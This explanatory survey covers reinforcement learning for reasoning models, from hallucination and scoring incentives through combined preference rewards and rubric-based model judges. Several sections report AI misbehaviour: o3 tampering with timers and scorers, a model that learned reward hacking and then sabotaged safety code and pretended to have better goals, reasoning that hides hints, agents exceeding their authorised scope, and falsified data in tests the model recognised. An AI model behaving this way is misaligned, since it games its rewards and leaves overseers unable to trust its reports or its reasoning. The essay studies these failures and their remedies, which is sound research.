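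The paper is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models, and according to OpenAI's summary, tests don't directly cause hallucinations. But the same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A policy guesses in half its attempts, with a 20% chance of being right, and says "I don't know" in the other half. Its average reward is 0.1. Guesses average 0.2 and "I don't know" earns 0, so training makes guessing more common. If wrong answers lose 1 point, guesses average −0.6 and the policy averages −0.3, so training makes guessing less common. Vempala (2025), who co-wrote the paper, makes this point about post-training in general in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. He says that treating "I don't know" as an error destroys a model's calibration.

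Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to change, because a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh hundreds that reward guessing. They also propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in each question, as some school examinations do. Letting models search the web helps, but when a search finds nothing, the scoring still favours a guess.

The argument explains why guessing would survive post-training, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the scoring causes, because the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules. Their three categories are also crude. A wrong date counts the same as a dangerous medical error, and a careful answer that gives only the season of someone's birth doesn't fit well into any of them.

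### Hallucination rates from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's new reasoning models invented facts more often than an older one. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results on PersonQA, which asks about people, and SimpleQA, which has about 4,000 short factual questions:

| Model | PersonQA, correct | PersonQA, hallucinated | SimpleQA, correct | SimpleQA, hallucinated |
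|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because small models know less. That doesn't explain o3, which answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. The company says that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, and that the cause needs more research. This fits the PersonQA results, in which 37% of o1's responses but only 8% of o3's were neither correct nor hallucinated, so o3 apparently declined to answer far less often. A reward for correct answers would have this effect, but OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show what changed between them.

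Later models show that a developer can reverse the trend. OpenAI compared o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, and the last two rows of this table add the scores that each would get per 100 questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |

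The newer model answered two percentage points fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but made about a third as many errors. It would still rank below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. The older model attempted 51 percentage points more of the questions and got only two points more right, which suggests that most of its extra guesses were wrong. This is a rough comparison because the two models differ in other ways.

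Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, introduced AA-Omniscience, a test that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI reports a different rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If both had answered half the questions correctly, they would have answered 46% and about 26% of all questions wrongly. Astra's share of correct answers was also four percentage points higher, so it hadn't improved only by refusing to answer.

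Similarly, OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on conversations where ChatGPT users had reported factual errors, and the difference was largest when the models did little reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't break down the improvement by training method, so we can't credit it to a change in rewards.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that doesn't reason before it answers, has the lowest rate on AA-Omniscience, at 1%. A 1% rate means that it declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly. The highest overall score was 44, for a version of Astra.

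### When a model learns to cheat

Rewards for correct answers can also reinforce reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by a route the designers didn't intend, such as changing the program that gives the score. OpenAI reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that o3 tried this in about 1% of its task attempts. The rate varied a lot between tasks. In one task, which was to make a calculation on a graphics chip run faster, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by making the timer record an implausibly short time.

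More reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily correct this. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits a set of small grid-based games designed to expose such problems, with language models as the players. It reports that reinforcement learning did not correct the failures, and argues that better exploration or credit assignment may not be enough either. The earlier tampering example would lead us to expect this, because training doesn't push a model away from cheating that always earns the full reward.

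In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning, choosing ones where they knew cheating would work. One trick was to end a program early with the exit code that signals success, so the tests appeared to pass.

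When the model learned the tricks, its scores on tests of other misbehaviour also got worse, although nobody had rewarded it for that misbehaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made reward hacking harder to detect. When they asked about its goals, in about half the responses its private reasoning involved pretending to have better goals than it did.

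The researchers next applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. This made the model behave well in conversations that resembled those prompts, but it continued to misbehave in agentic tasks such as programming, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. A developer who tested only conversations could have concluded that the problem was solved.

Three remedies reduced the misbehaviour. The most direct was to stop the model from cheating during training. The second was RLHF on a wider range of prompts, including some that resembled agentic work. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, which would be a nuisance to anyone who needs working code, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This fits the persona account described earlier.

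MacDiarmid and colleagues taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work, so their experiment shows what can happen but doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nevertheless concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely.

Another remedy restricts how training can change a model's weights. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the main directions in which training moved the weights changed much more in runs where the model learned a shortcut in maths than in clean runs. When they allowed updates only in directions taken from a clean reference, the model took up the shortcut later and kept more of its ability at the real task. The delay is useful if training ends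 before the model finds the shortcut, but the developer needs a reference known to be clean.

### Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

Reading the chain of thought may not reveal guessing or cheating, because a reward for the final answer doesn't require the reasoning to be the real source of that answer, or even to make sense. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used two measures to test how the reasoning changes during training with such rewards.

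The first, causal importance, asks whether the model needs its reasoning. The researchers cut the chain of thought off after each token in turn and made the model answer immediately. They compared the probability of its eventual answer at that point, p_k, with the probability after the full reasoning, p_T:

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. The score is therefore zero if a model is 90% sure of its answer before it writes any reasoning and stays 90% sure throughout.

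The other measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers deleted every mention of the answer from the text and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times. This standard is lenient because reasoning can pass even if it skips necessary steps.

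Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, with a reward that depended only on the answer. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, meaning the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. In geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and equations that led to the answer. In problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

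The researchers suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, so they trained another copy to answer directly. Direct answering was about five percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where both measures had ended low, but the reasoning model was 18 points more accurate on tasks where at least one measure had stayed high. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

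For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from o3-mini, without the final answers. With 64 examples followed by the same reinforcement learning, causal importance reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without examples, and sufficiency reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. More examples also tended to raise accuracy, from about 30% with none to between 50% and 63%.

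Adding either measure to the reward also worked, without any examples or loss of accuracy. A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the test after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the improvement remained. These extra rewards didn't make the model better at tasks where it had almost never succeeded, because they provide no information about how to solve those tasks.

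The experiments used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that had not already been trained as reasoning models, and many of the puzzles were easy enough to answer directly. A large model working on a hard proof probably depends much more on its reasoning, but larger models can also do more without it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than its predecessors could, and that its reasoning has become harder to monitor.

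Even reasoning that affects the answer may leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, the reasoning argued for the answer without telling the reader that the hint had prompted it.

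The researchers also tested whether more training on correct answers would make the model mention the hints in its reasoning more often. It did at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six such setups they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

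These hints were artificial, and a model can use one without much reasoning. More complicated cheating might need planning that shows up in the chain of thought. A chain of thought that openly describes cheating is useful evidence, but a developer who finds nothing wrong in the reasoning still can't conclude that the model reached its answer honestly.

### Penalties for cheating

Developers can make the reward depend on more than the answer. OpenAI says that it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in Astra's training tasks. To test whether this carried over to a new situation, the company gave its models extremely hard cybersecurity exercises and planted an easier way to get the solution outside the assigned target. With maximum reasoning and without the product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned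 problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts.

This is encouraging, especially because OpenAI says it built no training tasks to match the test. But the two models differ in much else, including their pretraining text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. OpenAI also warns that a test with two planted targets is weak evidence about other situations. In a simulation closer to ordinary work, based on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, a monitoring system still flagged rare cases of serious misbehaviour, 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol.

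Outside testers were more cautious. The UK's AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which Astra went beyond the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet. When the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly, Astra went beyond the scope in 2 of 500 runs. Explicit limits helped a great deal, but Astra hadn't reliably inferred them without being told. It often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

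Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness that it was being tested, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. Penalties during training could teach a model not to cheat, or only to avoid cheating when getting caught seems likely. It is hard to determine which the model has learned from tests that it recognises.

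The question matters in practice because in 2026 OpenAI's agents exceeded their authorised scope outside simulations, most seriously in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes this general kind of misbehaviour to overeagerness to complete tasks and an overly permissive reading of instructions. Rewards for success could encourage these tendencies, but OpenAI's explanation describes how the models behaved and doesn't establish that a particular training reward was the cause.

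## 2025 and 2026: training reasoning models on human ratings as well

Rewards for correct answers do little to improve a chatbot's manner. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained only with automatic checks, was strong at maths but poor at following instructions and at open-ended requests. Developers of reasoning chatbots therefore combine automatic checks with example conversations and with reward models that predict which reply people would prefer. They have to decide whether to give the reward model the chain of thought as well as the reply, and how to keep one kind of training from undoing the other.

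### The later stages of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek first trained its main model, R1, on example conversations, then used reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program could check. The reinforcement learning improved R1's maths and programming but had little effect on how often a model judge preferred its replies. *DeepSeek-R1* describes two further training stages that led the judge to prefer its replies more often.

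In the first of them, DeepSeek had the model write many solutions and kept the good ones as new training examples, a method called rejection sampling. It added examples of other work, such as writing, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. The updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a total of about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek took the non-reasoning examples from the training data of its earlier chatbot, DeepSeek-V3, so R1 learned part of its manner from the same conversations as V3.

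The final stage was reinforcement learning on a mixture of prompts, with the reward

reward = reward for reasoning tasks + reward for general requests + reward for language

The first term comes from automatic checks on maths, code and logic problems, and the second from reward models that score everything else. The third again rewards reasoning in the intended language.

DeepSeek built one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 rather than a person choosing the better response in each pair. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements, dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, and kept preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall. It trained the harmlessness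 model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines.

The stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek knows of no reliable rule for scoring tasks such as writing, so it trained the model on these tasks mainly with examples and kept the reinforcement learning short.

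| Test | Before the final stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| Preferred response (Arena-Hard) | 75.6% | 92.3% |
| Preferred response (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The preference scores rose by 17 and 25 percentage points, while maths scores held steady. But the Arena-Hard result probably overstates the improvement. DeepSeek-V3 used the Arena-Hard prompt format to choose between responses for the helpfulness model, so training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures. The five-point gain on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, is smaller but more convincing, because that test doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

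### Scoring the answer or the chain of thought

DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on both the reasoning and the answer, since either can contain dangerous or biased content. R1's weights are public and anyone who runs the model can read its chain of thought, so instructions for making a weapon would do as much damage there as in the answer.

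Training changes the chain of thought even when it isn't scored, because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. A well-rated answer therefore also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Training favours any reasoning that tends to produce well-rated answers, including a plan to flatter the user if raters like praise.

Scoring the reasoning as well can make this worse. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and a model makes four attempts. The reward model gives 3 points to an answer that praises the plan and 1 to a frank one. In one of the flattering attempts, the reasoning openly notes that the user wants praise. If the reward model reads the reasoning too, it deducts 2 points for that remark. The GRPO formula described earlier then gives these advantages:

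| Reasoning | Answer | Answer scored | Both scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to flatter | Praise | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| Discusses the business | Praise | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Discusses the business | Frank | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Discusses the business | Frank | −1.00 | −0.58 |

Flattery becomes more common whether the rating covers only the answer or the reasoning as well. If it covers only the answer, a developer who reads the reasoning can still find signs of flattery in some of it. If it covers both, training most strongly reinforces flattery that leaves no trace in the reasoning. Scoring the whole output for harmlessness carries a similar risk, because a model can raise its score by leaving suspicious remarks out of its reasoning without changing its behaviour.

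For this reason OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally done so while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour, such as deception, from its reasoning. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough training of this kind would make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

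Other developers have made the same mistake. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Graders may therefore see text that a developer's policy is meant to keep from them.

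Ordinary reinforcement learning might also make reasoning less informative, even if no grader sees it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful decline in monitorability at the scale of training OpenAI used at the time, and models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. The paper predates GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning OpenAI has described as harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning.

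Training can also reward reasoning without judging how it reads. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, start from questions with known good answers and reward a chain of thought for making the known answer more probable. The reward's usefulness depends on how they combine the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Suppose that without reasoning, the model gives nine of an answer's ten tokens a probability of 95% and the one informative token 5%, and that useful reasoning raises the informative token's probability to 50%. The ordinary average rises only from 0.86 to 0.905, so the reward hardly distinguishes useful reasoning from none, and the model may stop reasoning. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the probabilities' product) rises more, from 0.71 to 0.89.

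Wang and colleagues trained models with 3 to 8 billion weights this way and got better results on reasoning tests than with supervised fine-tuning. The method needs a reference answer to every question, but no checking program or reward model. It reinforces whatever reasoning leads to the reference answer, so if the reference answers were flattering, it would reinforce reasoning that leads to flattery.

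Scoring the reasoning with an ordinary reward model can also make the answers worse. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained one model with the reward model scoring only the reply and another with it scoring the reasoning too. The first model averaged 42.1 over seven tests and the second averaged 36.4, with the largest drop on chat. Reward models are trained on comparisons of finished replies, so their scores for rough planning notes are probably unreliable.

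### Reasoning before open-ended replies

Bhaskar and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning helps when no program can check the reply, as with an essay outline or a meal plan. They had models write a chain of thought before each reply, then scored the reply with a reward model trained on human preferences. For every model that reasoned, they trained another the same way but without reasoning.

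The models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. Most runs started with supervised fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real users. The models that reasoned scored 3 to 8 points higher on average on two of the chat tests, and the advantage held with PPO, GRPO and a version of DPO that used fresh samples. In the best pair, reasoning raised the AlpacaEval score from 45.6 to 58.7, barely changed the creative writing score (from 83.6 to 84.3) and slightly lowered a general knowledge score (from 71.7 to 70.0).

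Reasoning without suitable training didn't help. When the researchers told a 70-billion-weight Llama chatbot to plan before replying, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. An 8-billion-weight Llama model that had learned to reason from R1's solutions scored 23.8, while one of the same size that Bhaskar and colleagues had trained to reason about chat requests scored 52.3. A model can evidently learn to reason well about maths without learning to plan a good reply.

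The model's planning changed during training. After fine-tuning, it typically drew up sections and subsections and worked through a checklist. After reinforcement learning, it more often began by listing what the user had asked for, grouped its ideas into themes, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. The reward model received only the replies, so the plans changed only because some kinds of plan led to better-rated replies. The plans were short, averaging about 260 tokens. Cutting them off before 128 tokens lowered the average chat score from 35.4 to 27.2, while making the model continue planning past 512 tokens raised it to 37.5.

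Reasoning also sped up reward hacking. In one test, the researchers added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a reply contained the word "absolutely":

| Training steps | Replies with "absolutely", no reasoning | Replies with "absolutely", reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

Without this artificial bonus, both kinds of model learned familiar chatbot habits. Replies grew by about 170 words in both. The model without reasoning added nearly seven bullet points per reply, and the reasoning model added about three. But the reasoning model had a larger rise in how often it ended with a question meant to keep the conversation going, such as an offer to explain more (23 percentage points, compared with 18). It also had a larger rise in how often it praised its own reply, for example by calling it comprehensive (22 points,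 compared with 11). These figures come from a single pair of models, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

The trained models were also weak at following precise instructions. The Llama chatbot the researchers started from scored 75.6 on IF-Eval, but after training on chat it scored 61.2 without reasoning and 57.1 with it. The researchers blame the reward model, which cannot reliably detect whether a reply obeyed an instruction such as "do not use commas", though a short program could. R1's score on the same test rose during its final training stage, which included automatic checks, but those checks covered maths, code and logic, so they may not explain the rise.

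Language models gave most of the chat scores. On two of the three chat tests, the best 8-billion-weight model scored higher than GPT-4o, a far more capable chatbot in general, which suggests that the kind of reply the reward model favours scores especially well on these tests. As a check, people ranked replies to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the reply written after reasoning to the one written without it in 62% of cases. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time.

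### Separating the prompts from the reward

Training on maths with automatic checks differs from training on chat with a reward model in both the prompts and the source of the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward*. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, and used 5,000 prompts and the same PPO settings.

The maths prompts were competition problems. A second set, which the researchers call Web, contained questions with reference answers from several subjects, mostly science and engineering. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A program checked the maths answers, and a small language model compared the Web answers with the reference answers. In other runs, a reward model scored the whole response to the same prompts without being given a reference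 answer.

| Prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

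All the runs ended with similar maths and code scores. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts involved maths or statistics, yet training on them raised the MATH500 score almost as much as training on maths did. An analysis of the wrong answers found that reasoning errors had become less common, so the models hadn't just learned to format their answers correctly. Maths training kept a small lead on AIME, which is harder, at 14.3% compared with 11.7% for chat training.

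Chat scores depended on both the training prompts and the reward. Switching from an answer check to the reward model raised AlpacaEval scores by only 4.4 points when training used maths prompts, but by 12.7 points when it used Web prompts. A reward model has little basis for preferring one correct solution to a competition problem over another, while explanations of a topic in business or history can differ in many ways that readers care about. Training on more questions with an answer check didn't make up for the lack of a reward model. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained this way on 46 times as many Web questions, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

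Even so, training on maths raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9. Much of this gain probably came from learning to answer and then stop. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, and the maths-trained model on only 3.2%. Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small Llama chatbot that could already answer requests. Maths training raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 35.1.

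Longer replies explain some, but not most, of the chat gains. The median AlpacaEval reply had 729 tokens after chat training and between 434 and 440 after training with answer checks. When the researchers corrected the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, the chat-trained model still scored 77.0, compared with 62.8 for the maths-trained model. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave both models much lower AlpacaEval scores (21.9 and 8.9) but ranked them in the same order.

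There is more reason to be cautious about the finding that chat training improves maths as much as maths training does. Two runs of one setup with different random seeds differed by 2 points on MATH500, so the gap between 79.8 and 79.2 is too small to show which training is better. The results may also be similar because Qwen models improve easily. Even random rewards raised the maths scores of some earlier Qwen models, and Yin and colleagues report no run with random rewards. Their Llama chatbot's MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with maths training and to 47.2 with chat training, so there was little improvement to compare.

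The models also answered without long reasoning. Training limited each response to 3,072 tokens, and a typical MATH500 solution had around 500. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B both with and without a chain of thought:

| Training after fine-tuning | MATH-500, no reasoning | MATH-500, reasoning | AlpacaEval, no reasoning | AlpacaEval, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
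| None | 13.0 | 18.8 | 26.8 | 29.7 |
| Chat | 18.8 | 19.4 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Maths | 21.5 | 24.7 | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Half chat, half maths | 21.4 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 39.0 |

Without reasoning, chat training improved maths about two-thirds as much as maths training did, which roughly fits the Qwen results. With reasoning, it improved maths only about a tenth as much. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that a reward model for chat can't replace automatic checks when training a reasoning model to do maths.

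### Combining the two rewards

Both research groups found that a mixture keeps most of the maths gain but gives lower AlpacaEval scores than training on chat alone. Yin and colleagues tried several ways of combining maths and chat:

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, answer check for maths and reward model for chat | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
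| Maths with answer check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then maths with answer check | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The mixed runs may have scored lower on AlpacaEval because they trained on too few chat prompts, rather than because the two rewards conflict. Of their 5,000 prompts, 2,500 were for chat and the rest were about maths. When the researchers trained a model on 3,000 chat prompts alone, it scored 46.4, about the same as the mixed run with two sources of reward. Too little chat training may also have affected the mixed run of Bhaskar and colleagues, which had the same number of training steps as their other runs but spent half of them on maths.

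Training in sequence gives better evidence of a conflict, because each model completed a full round of both kinds of training. After chat training, a round of maths training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, while a round of training on Web questions lowered it only to 60.4. Training only on competition problems may therefore do more damage than training on checkable questions in general. On Arena-Hard, however, neither round changed the score by more than a point.

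Yin and colleagues conclude that the order of the two rounds decides which gains survive, but their evidence is weak. Starting with maths gave a MATH500 score 2.8 points higher and an AlpacaEval score 3.4 points lower than starting with chat. The MATH500 gap is not much more than the difference between two random seeds. The sequential runs also had twice as much training as the others, which could explain why starting with maths gave the highest maths scores. AlpacaEval scores also varied a lot during training, jumping from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of the chat-only run.

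DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking is a better reason to put preference rewards last. In that order, the policy can train on answer checks for thousands of steps and on the reward model's scores for only a short time. The small experiments can't test this argument properly because their reinforcement learning lasted only 60 to 120 steps per stage.

When developers use both rewards at once, they also have to put them on a common scale. An answer check gives 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores can cover a much wider range, so Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20. With PPO, the original scores would have made the chat prompts dominate each update. GRPO reduces this problem because it rescales the rewards for each prompt separately.

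### Evidence from larger models

Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model. After maths training with an answer check, the model scored 82.4 on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval. After chat training with a reward model, it scored 81.0 and 63.6. The pattern is the same as in the model half its size, but both models are small, so this is weak evidence about the largest chatbots.

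Results from R1, a model with 671 billion weights that reasons at length, confirm part of this. Training with automatic checks improved its maths but didn't consistently raise its preference scores. Both preference scores jumped in the final stage, which used preference rewards, and its maths didn't get worse. A large reasoning model can therefore gain from preference rewards without losing what it learned from automatic checks, at least over 400 steps.

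DeepSeek kept using automatic checks throughout the final stage of R1's training, so the results don't show whether training on chat alone would improve a large model's maths. DeepSeek also reports no version that went through the same stage without the reward models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in preference scores came from them.

All of these experiments also used reward models in place of people, and mostly measured success with model judges. The judges may share the reward models' biases, such as favouring long or confident replies. Only the 50-prompt comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues had people choose which reply they preferred, and its largest model, with 70 billion weights, was not involved in the training. For models of R1's size, the published scores show that preference rewards raise model judges' ratings, but are weaker evidence that people would like the replies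 as much.

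## 2025 and 2026: model judges and written criteria take over much of the rating

A reward model scores each reply without explaining the score, so developers have to infer which qualities it has learned to reward. A model judge can grade a reply against written criteria. By 2026 several developers were using model judges during training to reward replies that no program can check.

### From Constitutional AI to rubrics

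Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 to replace human ratings of harmlessness. It wrote a list of principles, and the model criticised and rewrote its own responses to fit them. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of responses, and its choices supplied the reward.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, trained the model to use written rules itself. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, the model learned to reason through a safety specification before answering, and it also behaved more safely in situations unlike those in its training.

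Both methods applied general rules, mostly about safety. A rubric can list what a good reply to one request should contain, so it covers ordinary helpfulness too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes several papers from 2025 on training models this way. In one, Gunjal and others used rubrics for synthetic medical data and raised the model's score on HealthBench, a test with rubrics written by physicians. In another, Viswanathan and others found that weighted checklists worked better than reward models.

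### How a judge turns a rubric into a reward

Suppose a user who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The policy replies, "Great question! Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, so paracetamol is usually a better choice." The judge reads the request, the reply and an invented rubric with four criteria, and decides whether the reply meets each one:

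| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Tells the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor | +3 | No | 0 |
| Suggests an alternative, such as paracetamol | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Flatters the user | −2 | Yes | −2 |

A program then combines the verdicts. Plesner and colleagues use the formula

r = Σ wⱼvⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

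where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward here is (5 + 2 − 2)/10, or 0.5. A reply that met all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones would get 1.

The rest of the training step works as before. Suppose GRPO samples three more replies, which get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average of all four scores is 0.5, so the first reply has an advantage of zero and training neither reinforces nor discourages it. If the judge had missed the flattery, the reply would have scored 0.7, its advantage would have been +0.65, and training would have reinforced the whole reply, including "Great question!"

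### Who writes the criteria

Experts write some rubrics. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest model tested met every expert criterion on only 40.4% of 75 difficult prompts. Replies earn credit for each criterion they meet, so a nearly complete reply still scores higher than a poor one.

Models can write rubrics far more cheaply than people can. For *MatrixReward* (2026), a DeepSeek model read four responses to each of 2,560 requests, then wrote three to five weighted criteria for each request. A Qwen model did the judging, so people supplied neither the criteria nor the verdicts.

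Training results depend on how a model generates the criteria. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with rubrics generated in several ways. The reward rose by 150–160% with the paper's own method and by 10–20% with earlier methods. A larger rise in reward doesn't prove that the replies are better, because the rubrics determine the reward, but the model trained with the new method also got the highest overall score on a separate test.

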